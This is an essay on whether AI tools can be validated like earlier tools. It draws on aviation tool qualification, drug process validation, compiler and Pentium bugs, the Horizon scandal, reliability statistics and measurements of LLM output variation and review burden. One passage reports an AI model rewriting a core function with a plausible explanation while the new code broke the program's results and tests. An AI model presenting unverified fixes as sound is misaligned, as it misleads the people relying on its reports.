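# Whether AI tools can be vetted like earlier industrial tools, and how their outputs can be checked without expertise

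## What it means to vet a tool before use

To vet a tool is to establish, before anyone relies on it, that it does its job well enough. Industry has done this for decades with measuring instruments, production lines and software. A firm can decide whether to trust a result in two ways. It can check that particular result, which is *output checking* (engineering standards mostly call it verification). Or it can use *validation*, which means running planned tests before use to show that the tool or process is fit for a stated purpose, and then accept the results it produces. Aviation and similar industries add a formal step called *tool qualification*, an approval that lets a firm use a tool's output without a separate check.

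Generative AI (systems such as chatbots and coding assistants that produce text, code or images on request) has put this practice in doubt. Many engineers, regulators and economists argue that validation cannot work for systems whose answers vary from one use to the next, so someone who knows the field must check every output. Their argument relies on an account of how industry treated earlier tools, but the written rules of aviation and drug manufacture show that this account is only partly right.

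### Software tools in aviation

Software that flies on an aircraft needs a regulator's approval as part of the aircraft. The usual standard, DO-178C from the US standards body RTCA, sorts airborne software into levels by the worst harm a failure could cause. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard's latest revision, lists the categories of harm. A catastrophic failure, which Level A software can cause, kills many people, usually with the loss of the airplane. A minor failure, the worst that Level D software can cause, might mean a little extra work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan.

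Engineers write and test this software with the help of other software. DO-330, a companion standard, covers how to qualify those tools, but most tools never need it. Drone makers had complained that qualification shut them out of useful tools. In response, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) restates the rule that a tool needs qualification only when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had set out the same rule in a 2003 order, which called for qualification only if the tool could insert or miss an error, its output would go unchecked, and it replaced or shortened a required step.

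A compiler, for example, turns human-readable source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one could put a fault into an aircraft. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that safety-critical projects typically leave the compiler unqualified, because engineers test the finished program and so check the compiler's output.

When a tool does need qualification, its role determines how strict the process is. The standard has three criteria:

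- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the firm also uses the result to justify dropping or cutting some other step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, and the firm relies on it only for the check that it performs.

The criterion and software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The FAA lists the TQL for each combination in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the circular that accepts these standards as one way of meeting US rules.

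| Qualification level | Tools that must reach it |
|---|---|
| TQL-1 (strictest) | Criterion 1 tools used on Level A software |
| TQL-2 | Criterion 1 tools used on Level B software |
| TQL-3 | Criterion 1 tools used on Level C software |
| TQL-4 | Criterion 1 tools used on Level D software, and criterion 2 tools used on Levels A and B |
| TQL-5 (lightest) | Criterion 2 tools used on Levels C and D, and criterion 3 tools used on any level |

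A code generator for a Level A system, for example, turns engineers' diagrams of the control logic into source code. If engineers review the code against the diagrams, the tool needs no qualification. If they skip the review, the tool falls under criterion 1 and must reach TQL-1, which means satisfying 76 objectives. According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), this takes a similar amount of effort to producing the airborne software itself. The tool's developer writes down every rule for translating diagrams into code, reviews the rules, and tests that the tool follows them. The firm that uses the tool then tests it again in its own environment to confirm that it meets the project's needs, including any that nobody wrote down.

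Qualifying the tool lets the firm do once the work it would otherwise repeat for every version of the software. Qualification gives confidence that the code contains whatever is in the diagram, but not that the diagram is right, so engineers must check the diagram separately. They must also confirm that the tool processed all of its input files, and they can only work out the code's longest running time after the code exists.

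The requirements for a test tool are much lighter. A code checker, which scans source code for breaches of a coding standard, falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool. LDRA, which sells such tools, puts its own suite in this class whatever the level of the aircraft software. The requirements are lighter because, as the FAA explained in 2003, a checker can only miss an error that already exists, so two separate processes have to fail before the error reaches an aircraft. Criterion 2 applies when a firm also relies on a checking tool to justify reducing other work. Rapita Systems, another vendor, gives the example of a firm that tests its diagrams thoroughly, uses a qualified code generator, and on that basis reduces its checking of the generated code. The tool that tests the diagrams then needs TQL-4 at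 Levels A and B.

Pothon also describes two less obvious routes. A firm can qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 and keep records while using it. If the records show that a later check never catches anything the tool missed, the firm can use them to argue for a higher level and drop that check. Alternatively, the firm can leave a tool unqualified and have a qualified tool check its output, provided that no single error could affect both tools.

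At least under the previous version of the standard, firms rarely qualified the tools that write code. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007), a study sponsored by the FAA, found only a handful of qualified development tools. The standard already required a check after each step of translation, so firms could get the same result with much less effort by checking the output than by qualifying the tool. The tools that did qualify were mostly simple in-house utilities, small enough to test almost exhaustively. This evidence is old and partly anecdotal, since no central register of qualified tools existed, and many vendors now sell ready-made qualification packages. But it suggests that when a tool could insert errors, aviation firms normally checked its output.

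### Drug manufacture and the validated state

A company that fills vials with a sterile drug cannot test every vial it sells, because testing a vial for sterility uses up the contents. It can test only a sample, so it has to establish trust in the process.

*Process Validation* (2011), guidance for manufacturers from the US drug regulator, the FDA, divides validation into three stages. In process design, the company defines the commercial process from what it learned during development and scale-up. In process qualification, it assesses whether that process can make the product reproducibly. In continued process verification, which has no end date, it gathers evidence during routine production that the process remains under control.

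A central test for the vial line is the aseptic process simulation, or media fill. Drapeau (2026), who has run media fills, describes them in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines.) Operators run the line under representative conditions and perform every manual intervention the real process requires, but they fill the vials with a nutrient medium instead of the drug. If microbes get in, they grow and become visible. A single result covers the room, the equipment and the people. Drapeau recalls a media fill that failed because of technique, not equipment.

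A pass is useful only while the line stays close to what the company tested. A process or tool that stays this close is in its *validated state*. Drapeau calls this state "a claim about continuity", meaning that earlier evidence still applies because the later system is sufficiently connected to the one tested. To keep that claim valid, the company uses *change control*, a procedure for recording every change, such as a new stopper supplier or a rebuilt filling head, and deciding whether it must test again.

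In aviation, the FAA likewise expects an analysis of what is affected when a qualified tool or its working environment changes, followed by any retesting the analysis calls for. Each qualification applies to only one airborne system, even if the tool stays the same. To reuse the earlier work on another system, according to Pothon, a firm must show that the tool version, environment and operational requirements are the same and that the qualification level is no higher than before.

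The drug maker's procedure allows for differences between vials and between shifts. BioPharm International describes a sound validation program as one that detects variation, finds its sources and size, and controls it in proportion to the risk. Some of what drug companies validate is variable by nature, and Drapeau gives the example of potency tests that use living cells. Companies control these tests by setting acceptance limits and monitoring performance. Operators vary even more, and companies handle that with training, procedures and repeated assessment.

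### Deterministic and stochastic tools

A *deterministic* tool always gives the same output for the same input, while a *stochastic* tool can give different outputs. To measure how close a stochastic tool comes to being deterministic, one can run it many times on one input and calculate the share of runs that agree, which is its *repeatability*. Repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, since a deterministic tool with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time. But a test that exposes the bug once will expose it again.

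In aviation, DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified. Kornecki quotes its definition of a deterministic tool as one that produces the same output for the same input data in the same environment. The FAA wrote in 2003 that people often read this too strictly, and that a tool could count as deterministic if someone could show that every possible variation of the output for a given input was correct. Its example was a diagram editor that stored entries in a varying order the user could not control, but whose output could still be shown to be correct. The FAA kept the strict reading for any tool that affected the final program loaded into the aircraft. It has since deleted the chapter containing this passage, so the passage is no longer current guidance. It still shows that the regulator wanted tool output that could be shown to be correct, and requiring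 identical output was the easiest way to get that.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually stochastic, meaning that their output is partly random. A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 94% and "Sydney" 5% after "The capital of Australia is", about one run in twenty will name the wrong city, and the rest of the text will build on that error. Users of some models can switch off the random draw, so that the software always takes the most probable token. That would prevent the error here, but on any question where the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, the software would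 produce that wrong answer every time.

Drapeau argues that randomness alone cannot settle whether AI can be validated, since drug makers already validate variable processes. The harder problem, in Drapeau's view, is a combination: the outputs vary, the user often cannot inspect the training data, the model's probabilities need not correspond to factual correctness, and the vendor may alter the model on its own schedule. Vendor changes can undermine the validated state because a company cannot put a change through change control if it never learns of it. European regulators had a similar concern and proposed, in a draft known as Annex 22, that drug makers keep generative models out of critical manufacturing uses.

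### The argument under test

In the engineering blog post *DO-178C Traceability*, leocamello asks whether a probabilistic system can produce the evidence that a deterministic process requires. People who answer no also tend to conclude that AI tools cannot be vetted as earlier tools were and will save much less work than they seem to. Their argument has four premises.

1. **Earlier tools behave the same way each time, so one validation covers later use.** Taken literally, this is too strong. Drug makers validate processes that vary, and aviation firms mostly checked the output of tools that wrote code. A more defensible version is that earlier tools varied within limits that somebody had measured, and that change control gave warning when those limits might no longer hold.

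2. **AI tools do not behave the same way each time, so someone must check each output.** The quantity at issue is the *review burden*, the share of a tool's output that a person must still check to keep errors below a set limit. This premise puts it at 100%. It could be lower if the tool gave a usable *confidence signal*, a statement of how sure it is, but such a signal helps only if wrong answers receive lower scores than right ones.

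3. **Only domain experts can do the checking.** A *domain expert* is a person trained and experienced in the field to which the output belongs. The fear is that anyone else will commit *false acceptance*, passing a wrong output as right. Experts are not immune either, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny.

4. **The experts' time offsets the gain.** Whatever time the tool saves in producing the work, checking takes back all or most of it, and it takes it from the people whose time costs the most.

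## What testing can prove about deterministic and stochastic tools

The first two premises of the argument rest on a contrast between deterministic earlier tools and stochastic AI tools. In practice people use "deterministic" for four properties that can come apart, and only the first belongs to its strict meaning:

- **Same output:** the tool gives one answer to one input, however often it runs.
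- **Carry-over:** success on the inputs that somebody tested is good evidence of success on inputs that nobody tested.
- **No unnoticed change:** the version in use is the version that somebody tested, or else the user knows that it has changed.
- **Visible failure:** when the tool goes wrong, the user can tell.

Engineers can make a language model give the same output for the same input. Turning off random sampling removes much of the variation, but according to Cowan, head of AI and data science innovation at the bank NatWest, some remains, and removing it is complex and expensive. A firm can also rule out unnoticed changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines. It has less control over a vendor's service because, as Drapeau points out, the vendor can change its standing instructions and safety filters as well as the model.

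No setting on a language model ensures that its success on past inputs will carry over to new ones, or that its failures will be visible. A model that has summarized a thousand contracts correctly may misstate the next one, and the bad summary can read as smoothly as the good ones. Many older tools had the same shortcomings.

### Older tools with hidden faults

Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, gave the same answer to the same division every time, and a few of those answers were wrong. To divide quickly, the chip looked up each digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a microscope analysis of the chip's circuits, traces the fault to 16 missing entries, caused by a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Eleven of them did no harm, but at the other five the chip read 0 instead of 2, and the later steps of the division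 could not correct the error.

Intel's own tests found the Pentium's division fault in May 1994. Only about one value in 9 billion triggered it, so the company considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that three Pentium computers calculated 1/824633702441 incorrectly, while older machines got it right. Less than two months later, after much bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

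Intel estimated that the fault would give an average user one error every 27,000 years, while IBM put the rate as high as one every 24 days. In Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt explained that Intel had incorrectly assumed that users feed the chip random numbers. Subtracting 1.1 from 4.1, for example, leaves a number that the computer displays as 3.0 but stores as something slightly different. Dividing by numbers like that raised the error rate to about one in a million, and the rate could reach one in a few thousand in the most vulnerable applications. A test on random numbers, however long, would have understated the failure rate for some customers by a factor of thousands.

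People compare AI with compilers more often than with any other tool. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical systems, turned some valid programs into wrong code without warning. For example, one version of GCC compiled a simple comparison so that 1 was greater than 255.

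The compilers' standard test suites had missed these bugs. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to the suites for GCC and LLVM, the share of the compilers' code that the tests ran rose by less than one percentage point. The old tests had probably run most of the faulty code, but not with inputs that made it fail.

New versions could also make things worse. On a million random programs, LLVM 2.2 produced wrong code about 0.17% of the time and version 2.4 about 7.5%, before the rate fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Random programs are harsher tests than ordinary ones, so working programmers would not have met these rates. Still, a firm that tested version 2.2 and then upgraded to 2.4 without testing again would have been relying on results from a much more reliable version. Intensive testing with Csmith also missed wrong-code bugs in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler, seven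 of which Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson later found with a modified version of Csmith.

Comparison with another machine could at least reveal Pentium and compiler errors. Errors were much harder to see in Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show a shortfall in a branch's accounts when no money was missing. These false shortfalls looked the same as real ones, and the Post Office took them as proof of theft, fraud or false accounting.

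The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that the company's Horizon software could produce false data. Branch managers began complaining almost at once. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that had not happened. About 10,000 people are now eligible for compensation. In 2019 the High Court found that the system used from 2000 to 2010 was "not remotely robust" (Henderson Chambers, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, 2020). Its 2010 replacement also had faults, including one listed in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) that occurred mostly between August and October of that year.

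Horizon was ordinary business software, the kind that the argument against AI treats as safe to rely on. Its bugs did so much damage because the Post Office had a policy of trusting every output, even when people with direct knowledge of the cash disputed particular results.

### How many clean tests are enough

Engineers use probability to describe the reliability of a deterministic program, even though the program either handles a given input correctly or does not. Butler and Finelli explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The program receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its surroundings, so its failures occur at random.

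Suppose that input $x$ makes up a share $w(x)$ of real use, and that the tool fails on $x$ with probability $f(x)$. The failure rate per use is then

$$p = \sum_x w(x)\,f(x)$$

$f(x)$ is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic tool, such as a compiler, but can be any value from 0 to 1 for a stochastic tool, such as a chatbot. If testers draw inputs in the proportions that occur in real use and run the tool once on each, every test fails with probability $p$ for either kind of tool, so the arithmetic that follows applies to both.

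The chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a failure rate as high as $p$ is hard to reconcile with a clean record. Setting it to exactly 5% gives the highest rate that the record still allows, the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Passing 300 tests with no failures supports a claim that the tool fails at most 1% of the time, and passing 3,000 supports a claim of at most 0.1%. If one of $n$ tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so supporting the 1% claim takes about 475 tests.

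Factories have long used this reasoning to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts after testing a sample, a practice called acceptance sampling. Butler and Finelli set out the two mistakes that a tester must balance. Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad product, and producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. Suppose that a firm can live with a tool that fails 0.5% of the time but not with one that fails 1% of the time. Two possible rules compare as follows:

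| Rule for accepting the tool | Chance that a tool failing 1% of the time passes | Chance that a tool failing 0.5% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tests, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% |
| 3,000 tests, up to 20 failures allowed | under 4% | 92% |

Both tests protect the firm, but the shorter one also rejects most good tools. The longer one avoids this, and it works even though the accepted tool is known to make mistakes.

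Determinism helps in one respect, because a deterministic tool that handles an input correctly once will do so every time until the tool changes. If there are few enough possible inputs, engineers can try them all, which is roughly how aviation firms qualified their small in-house utilities. With a stochastic tool, one correct result proves little, even for the input tested. Showing that the tool fails less than 1% of the time on that input takes about 300 runs without a failure.

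These sample sizes are manageable for a lot of office work, but someone has to judge whether each test answer is right. Butler and Finelli noted that this judging often makes a test slower than real use. If a domain expert must grade 3,000 answers before a firm adopts an AI tool, the firm gains only if it then uses the same version for far more than 3,000 answers on the same kind of task. The firm must also be able to tolerate the remaining errors. A tool that fails 1% of the time will produce about 100 wrong answers in 10,000, and the test results don't show which ones are wrong.

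At the strictest levels, testing alone is hopeless for any complex tool. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. That is less extravagant than it sounds, since it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With hours in place of separate tests, the same rule gives

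$$t \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}} = 3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

or about 340,000 years without a failure.

Both papers reached figures of this size by other methods. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a tool has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. For that observer, the probability of the tool surviving a further $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Butler and Finelli used a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, seeing one failure would take 10 billion hours on average, which is 1.14 million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

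Fixing faults found during testing does not close the gap, because the most frequent faults turn up first and later repairs improve reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command-and-control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait until the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Each repair might also add a new fault, and the surest way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

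Aviation firms therefore never proved by testing alone that their most critical software was good enough. They also relied on reviews, records of how engineers built it and arguments about its structure, as do standards such as DO-330. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) showed that engineers can still quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warned that firms that merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

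### When old test results stop applying

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tool has not changed since testing. Both assumptions can fail for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a failure rate applies to a product in a particular setting, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. Pentium customers likewise found that the chip's failure rate depended on how they used it.

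Littlewood and Strigini also explain why carry-over is so weak in software. A physical structure that survives a heavy load will normally survive a lighter one, so engineers can test it with heavier loads than it will meet in use and keep the difference as a safety margin. Software has no such scale of stress. It fails on particular, often obscure combinations of circumstances, and two inputs that look almost identical can lead to quite different results.

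Testing can prove even less when prompts are open-ended. If a firm uses a model only to extract the total from its suppliers' invoices, it can test the model on 300 past invoices drawn at random, and next month's invoices will probably be similar. But if it gives staff a general assistant, there is no fixed population of prompts to sample. Each person words requests differently, attaches different documents and tries new tasks after the old ones go well. Three hundred error-free answers to last month's prompts therefore support a claim about that month's prompts, but are weak evidence about later ones.

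A test of one task may not cover another, even when both use the same material. Drapeau gives the example of a drug company's records of past deviations, meaning departures from approved procedure. Evidence that a model can find and summarize related deviations is not evidence that it can work out the root cause of a new one. Drapeau also points out that, unlike with conventional software, the test cases or close copies of them may have been in the model's training data, in which case a good score partly measures memory. A firm can't rule this out unless it can inspect the training data.

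The tests must be independent too. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 results but only 30 samples of what users ask. If the model reliably fails on a type of prompt that isn't among those 30, the extra runs won't reveal it.

Having several tools do the same job multiplies reliability only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini suggest, is that some inputs are harder for everybody. Yang and colleagues saw no such overlap among unrelated compilers, so shared failures are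 not inevitable, but a firm would have to measure how often they occur.

Any update to the tool in principle resets the count of clean tests to zero unless somebody can show that the update does not affect the task. With conventional software, an engineer can often show this by reading the changed lines. When a vendor retrains a language model, the customer has no list of changed behaviors to examine and must run the tests again. If updates come every few months and each calls for 3,000 graded answers, validation becomes ongoing work.

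### Variable processes and variable people

A tool can be validated even if its results vary, as drug makers' potency tests with living cells show. Banks likewise work with measured error rates in fraud detection. Cowan describes a typical detection model as deterministic when it runs, but nobody can prove from first principles that its predictions are right. The bank can only estimate from past data that a prediction should be correct about 95% of the time, and it must keep monitoring the model in case customers' behavior changes.

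The comparison with cell-based tests makes language models look somewhat better than they are. A potency test returns a number, and its errors mostly scatter around the true value, so averaging four independent repeats cuts the scatter in half. Language models often make errors that can't be averaged, such as naming Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. Some errors are also far more serious than others, and a single failure rate doesn't show the difference. A firm would need separate limits for, say, clumsy wording and an invented test result. The limit for serious errors should be lower, and it would take many more tests to show that a model meets it.

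Drapeau proposes treating AI much as drug makers treat their operators, who also vary. A company would qualify a particular combination of person, system, version and use, and would have to reassess whether it still works if any of the four changed. Testing the combination is sensible because it captures the person's oversights as well as the model's errors.

An employer can infer more from a short test of a person than from the same test of a model. An examiner who sets a trainee accountant 100 questions knows from long experience which human skills go together. For instance, someone who can consolidate the accounts of several companies can almost certainly add a column of figures. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the examiner starts with a strong prior belief, and the test only has to confirm it. Without that experience, the evidence must come from the tests alone, and far more of them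 are needed.

A fair test would determine whether the tool makes fewer or less harmful errors than the people who now do the work, but Drapeau observes that most organizations have never measured the error rate of the manual process they want to automate. Until they do, they cannot show that a model with a 1% failure rate is worse than that process.

### What a compiler has that a language model lacks

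Defenders of the original contrast can accept everything said so far about buggy compilers. Their best reply is that a compiler has a specification. According to *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article from the software security firm Trail of Bits, a compiler must preserve the meaning of the programmer's code, and any unintentional change to that meaning is a bug. An instruction such as "fix the authentication bug" sets no comparable standard, because it doesn't specify which login system the user has, what counts as fixed or which kinds of attack matter.

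The firm's own example shows that randomness is not the root of the problem. In late 2025 the article's author asked three leading models to translate a short C function, which adds one to a whole number, into Python. All three gave the same translation. It matches the original except when the number is already the largest the C variable can hold. In that case the C standard permits any behavior, while Python returns a larger number. Whether this difference matters depends on what the original programmer expected to happen. The code does not record that, so a user would need to know the context to tell whether the translation was safe, even though the models agreed.

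Cowan distinguishes whether a tool's output varies from whether people know it to be correct by logic or only by experience. A program that estimates pi by random sampling gives a different answer on each run, but mathematicians can prove that the method works. People can learn how often a fraud detector is right only from data, even if it gives the same answer on each run. The main difference between a compiler and a language model is that people can use logic to show that a compiler's output is correct.

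The strongest demonstration is CompCert, a C compiler whose core comes with a computer-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing it with random programs. They found six bugs in a part that the proof did not cover, and two more that arose because the formal description of one processor left out a size limit. The version under development in early 2011 was the only compiler they tested that they could not get to produce wrong code. Unlike testing, a proof of this kind covers every input, but it is only as good as the descriptions it starts from. Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, notes that anyone who relies on the proof must also make sure that its formal accounts of C and of the processor are right. CompCert is a good candidate for the first exception to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 claim that no practical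 problem was yet simple and well understood enough for a proof to give near-complete assurance.

The defenders are right that nobody can prove a language model's answers to open-ended prompts correct, because correctness has no formal definition there. This matters less in everyday practice, since most compilers in use haven't been proved correct either. People trust them because of long use and tests of the finished programs.

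Defenders can add that deterministic faults are easier to repair. Nicely's division failed every time, so other people could repeat it. The engineer Tim Coe worked out from the wrong answers alone how the Pentium divided and where it went wrong, and Intel corrected the chip's lookup table. The developers of GCC and LLVM fixed most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported, often within hours in LLVM's case. One saved test case can then show whether a repaired fault comes back. A language model's error, by contrast, may not appear on the second attempt. The vendor can retrain the model to make the error rarer, but it has no missing table entry to fill in, and the retraining may change other answers.

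This advantage is a good reason to trust a mature compiler more than a language model, but it does not prove that somebody must check every output of the model. If a firm uses a fixed version of the model for a narrow, repeated task and can tolerate a known rate of error, it can measure that rate and decide to check less. Open-ended work has no stable error rate to measure, so checking only some of the outputs is much harder to justify.

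A specification can also help after the model has finished. Trail of Bits describes a case in which Vendetect, its tool for spotting copied code, crashed on a developer's computer. The developer asked the AI model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a core function, rewrote it and submitted a detailed explanation. The engineer who had written Vendetect found the explanation plausible, and the new code stopped the crash. But the program now produced empty results and failed its existing automated tests. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's computer treated as the same.

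## Measurements of AI tools run repeatedly on the same task

The second premise of the argument is that people must check 100% of an AI tool's output because the output varies. Researchers can measure both the variation and the checking needed by giving a tool the same task several times, comparing the results, and calculating how much of the output a person would have to check to keep errors below a limit.

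### Why identical prompts get different answers

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero stops it from choosing tokens at random, but its outputs still vary somewhat between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Rounding is the first part of the explanation. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and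 got 102 different totals.

The order of the calculations changes mainly because a server groups requests from many users into batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the chip splits up its sums. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical.

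These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token ranks highest. But if two tokens are almost tied, a small difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer builds on the new choice. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight gave as "New York City". Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

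Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model runs more slowly. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after one improvement. The company had put little effort into making the fix faster. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a version of the method for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

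A firm that runs its own model can therefore get the same output every time if it uses extra computing time and keeps the same chips and software, but this does not make the output more accurate.

Most people use models with random sampling switched on, so a model can get the same question right in one run and wrong in another. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave models 161 tasks based on scientific images, such as reading a protein's weight from a laboratory gel, and ran each task three times. Judged by their best attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were about equal, each solving about three-quarters of the tasks at least once. But GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the tasks in all three runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45%. Kimi's result therefore depended on the run for about 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra.

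### Six financial tasks, three runs each

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, went on to measure how much of the output a person would have to check. Ahuja, an independent researcher, chose six document tasks of a kind that regulated financial firms do every day. Four models did each task: two closed models, which only their vendors can run, and two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ahuja set up each model in three ways:

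- **Plain:** the model simply does the task.
- **Governed:** the model must also cite a source passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline if the document does not support an answer.
- **Verified:** the model does all of that, then rereads its output against the source and corrects it.

Six tasks, four models and three setups make 72 combinations. Each ran three times at temperature zero, which gave 5,093 scored elements, such as a single fee or a single name match. Accuracy differed widely between tasks:

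| Task | Accuracy | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Extract 12 fields from a fund document | 100% | 99.3% |
| Screen names against a reference list | 98.3% | 100% |
| Summarize a filing, with citations | 96.4% | not measured |
| Categorize a client under EU investment rules | 88.9% | 96.9% |
| Compare fees and withdrawal terms across four filings | 88.1% | 53.3% |
| Reconcile an account balance with its transactions | 79.9% | 90.6% |

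In name screening, repeated runs always agreed, yet 1.7% of the elements were wrong, so running the task again would not have exposed any of the errors. In field extraction, every answer was right, but a few repeated runs did not match exactly, presumably because they differed only in format.

The figure for reconciliation is low mostly because of one open-weight model, which scored 31.9%. The other three scored between 92% and 99%, and without the weak model the average would be about 96%. Ahuja concludes that tasks involving arithmetic or applying a rule are harder to automate, but for arithmetic these results are better evidence that the choice of model matters. The weak model did no better than chance at judging whether a balance reconciled. Half the test cases contained a planted discrepancy, so a demonstration that used one case and asked only that question would have made the model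 look competent about half the time.

Ahuja judged every combination against two standards. To pass the demonstration standard, it had to get everything right on one case in one run, which is roughly what managers see when somebody shows them a new tool. The production standard had four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** at least 99% of elements are right across all cases and repeats.
- **Reproducibility:** the same input gives the same output every time.
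- **Groundedness:** at least 95% of the cited passages really occur in the source.
- **Detectability:** the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration standard and 32 passed the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 fell short on accuracy, 15 on detectability, 8 on reproducibility and 6 on groundedness, with many failing more than one criterion. Variation between runs was the sole reason for failure in three cases. Most of these tools needed checking because they made too many mistakes, which weakens the second premise, that checking is needed because outputs vary.

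The 32 passes are weaker evidence than they look. Each combination averaged about 70 scored elements, so one error would usually have failed it under the 99% rule. But by the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 70 independent tests is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. These tests were also not independent, because every case appeared three times.

### How much a person would have to check

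To measure the review burden, Ahuja assumed that a reviewer checks the least confident answers first and stops at some level of confidence. Ahuja set that level using half the cases and tested it on the other half, with a 1% limit on the errors remaining after review.

| Setup | Share of output to check | Combinations that stayed within the 1% limit | Accuracy before review | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
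| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 96.2% | 9.7 seconds |
| Governed | 49% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 seconds |
| Verified | 44% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 seconds |

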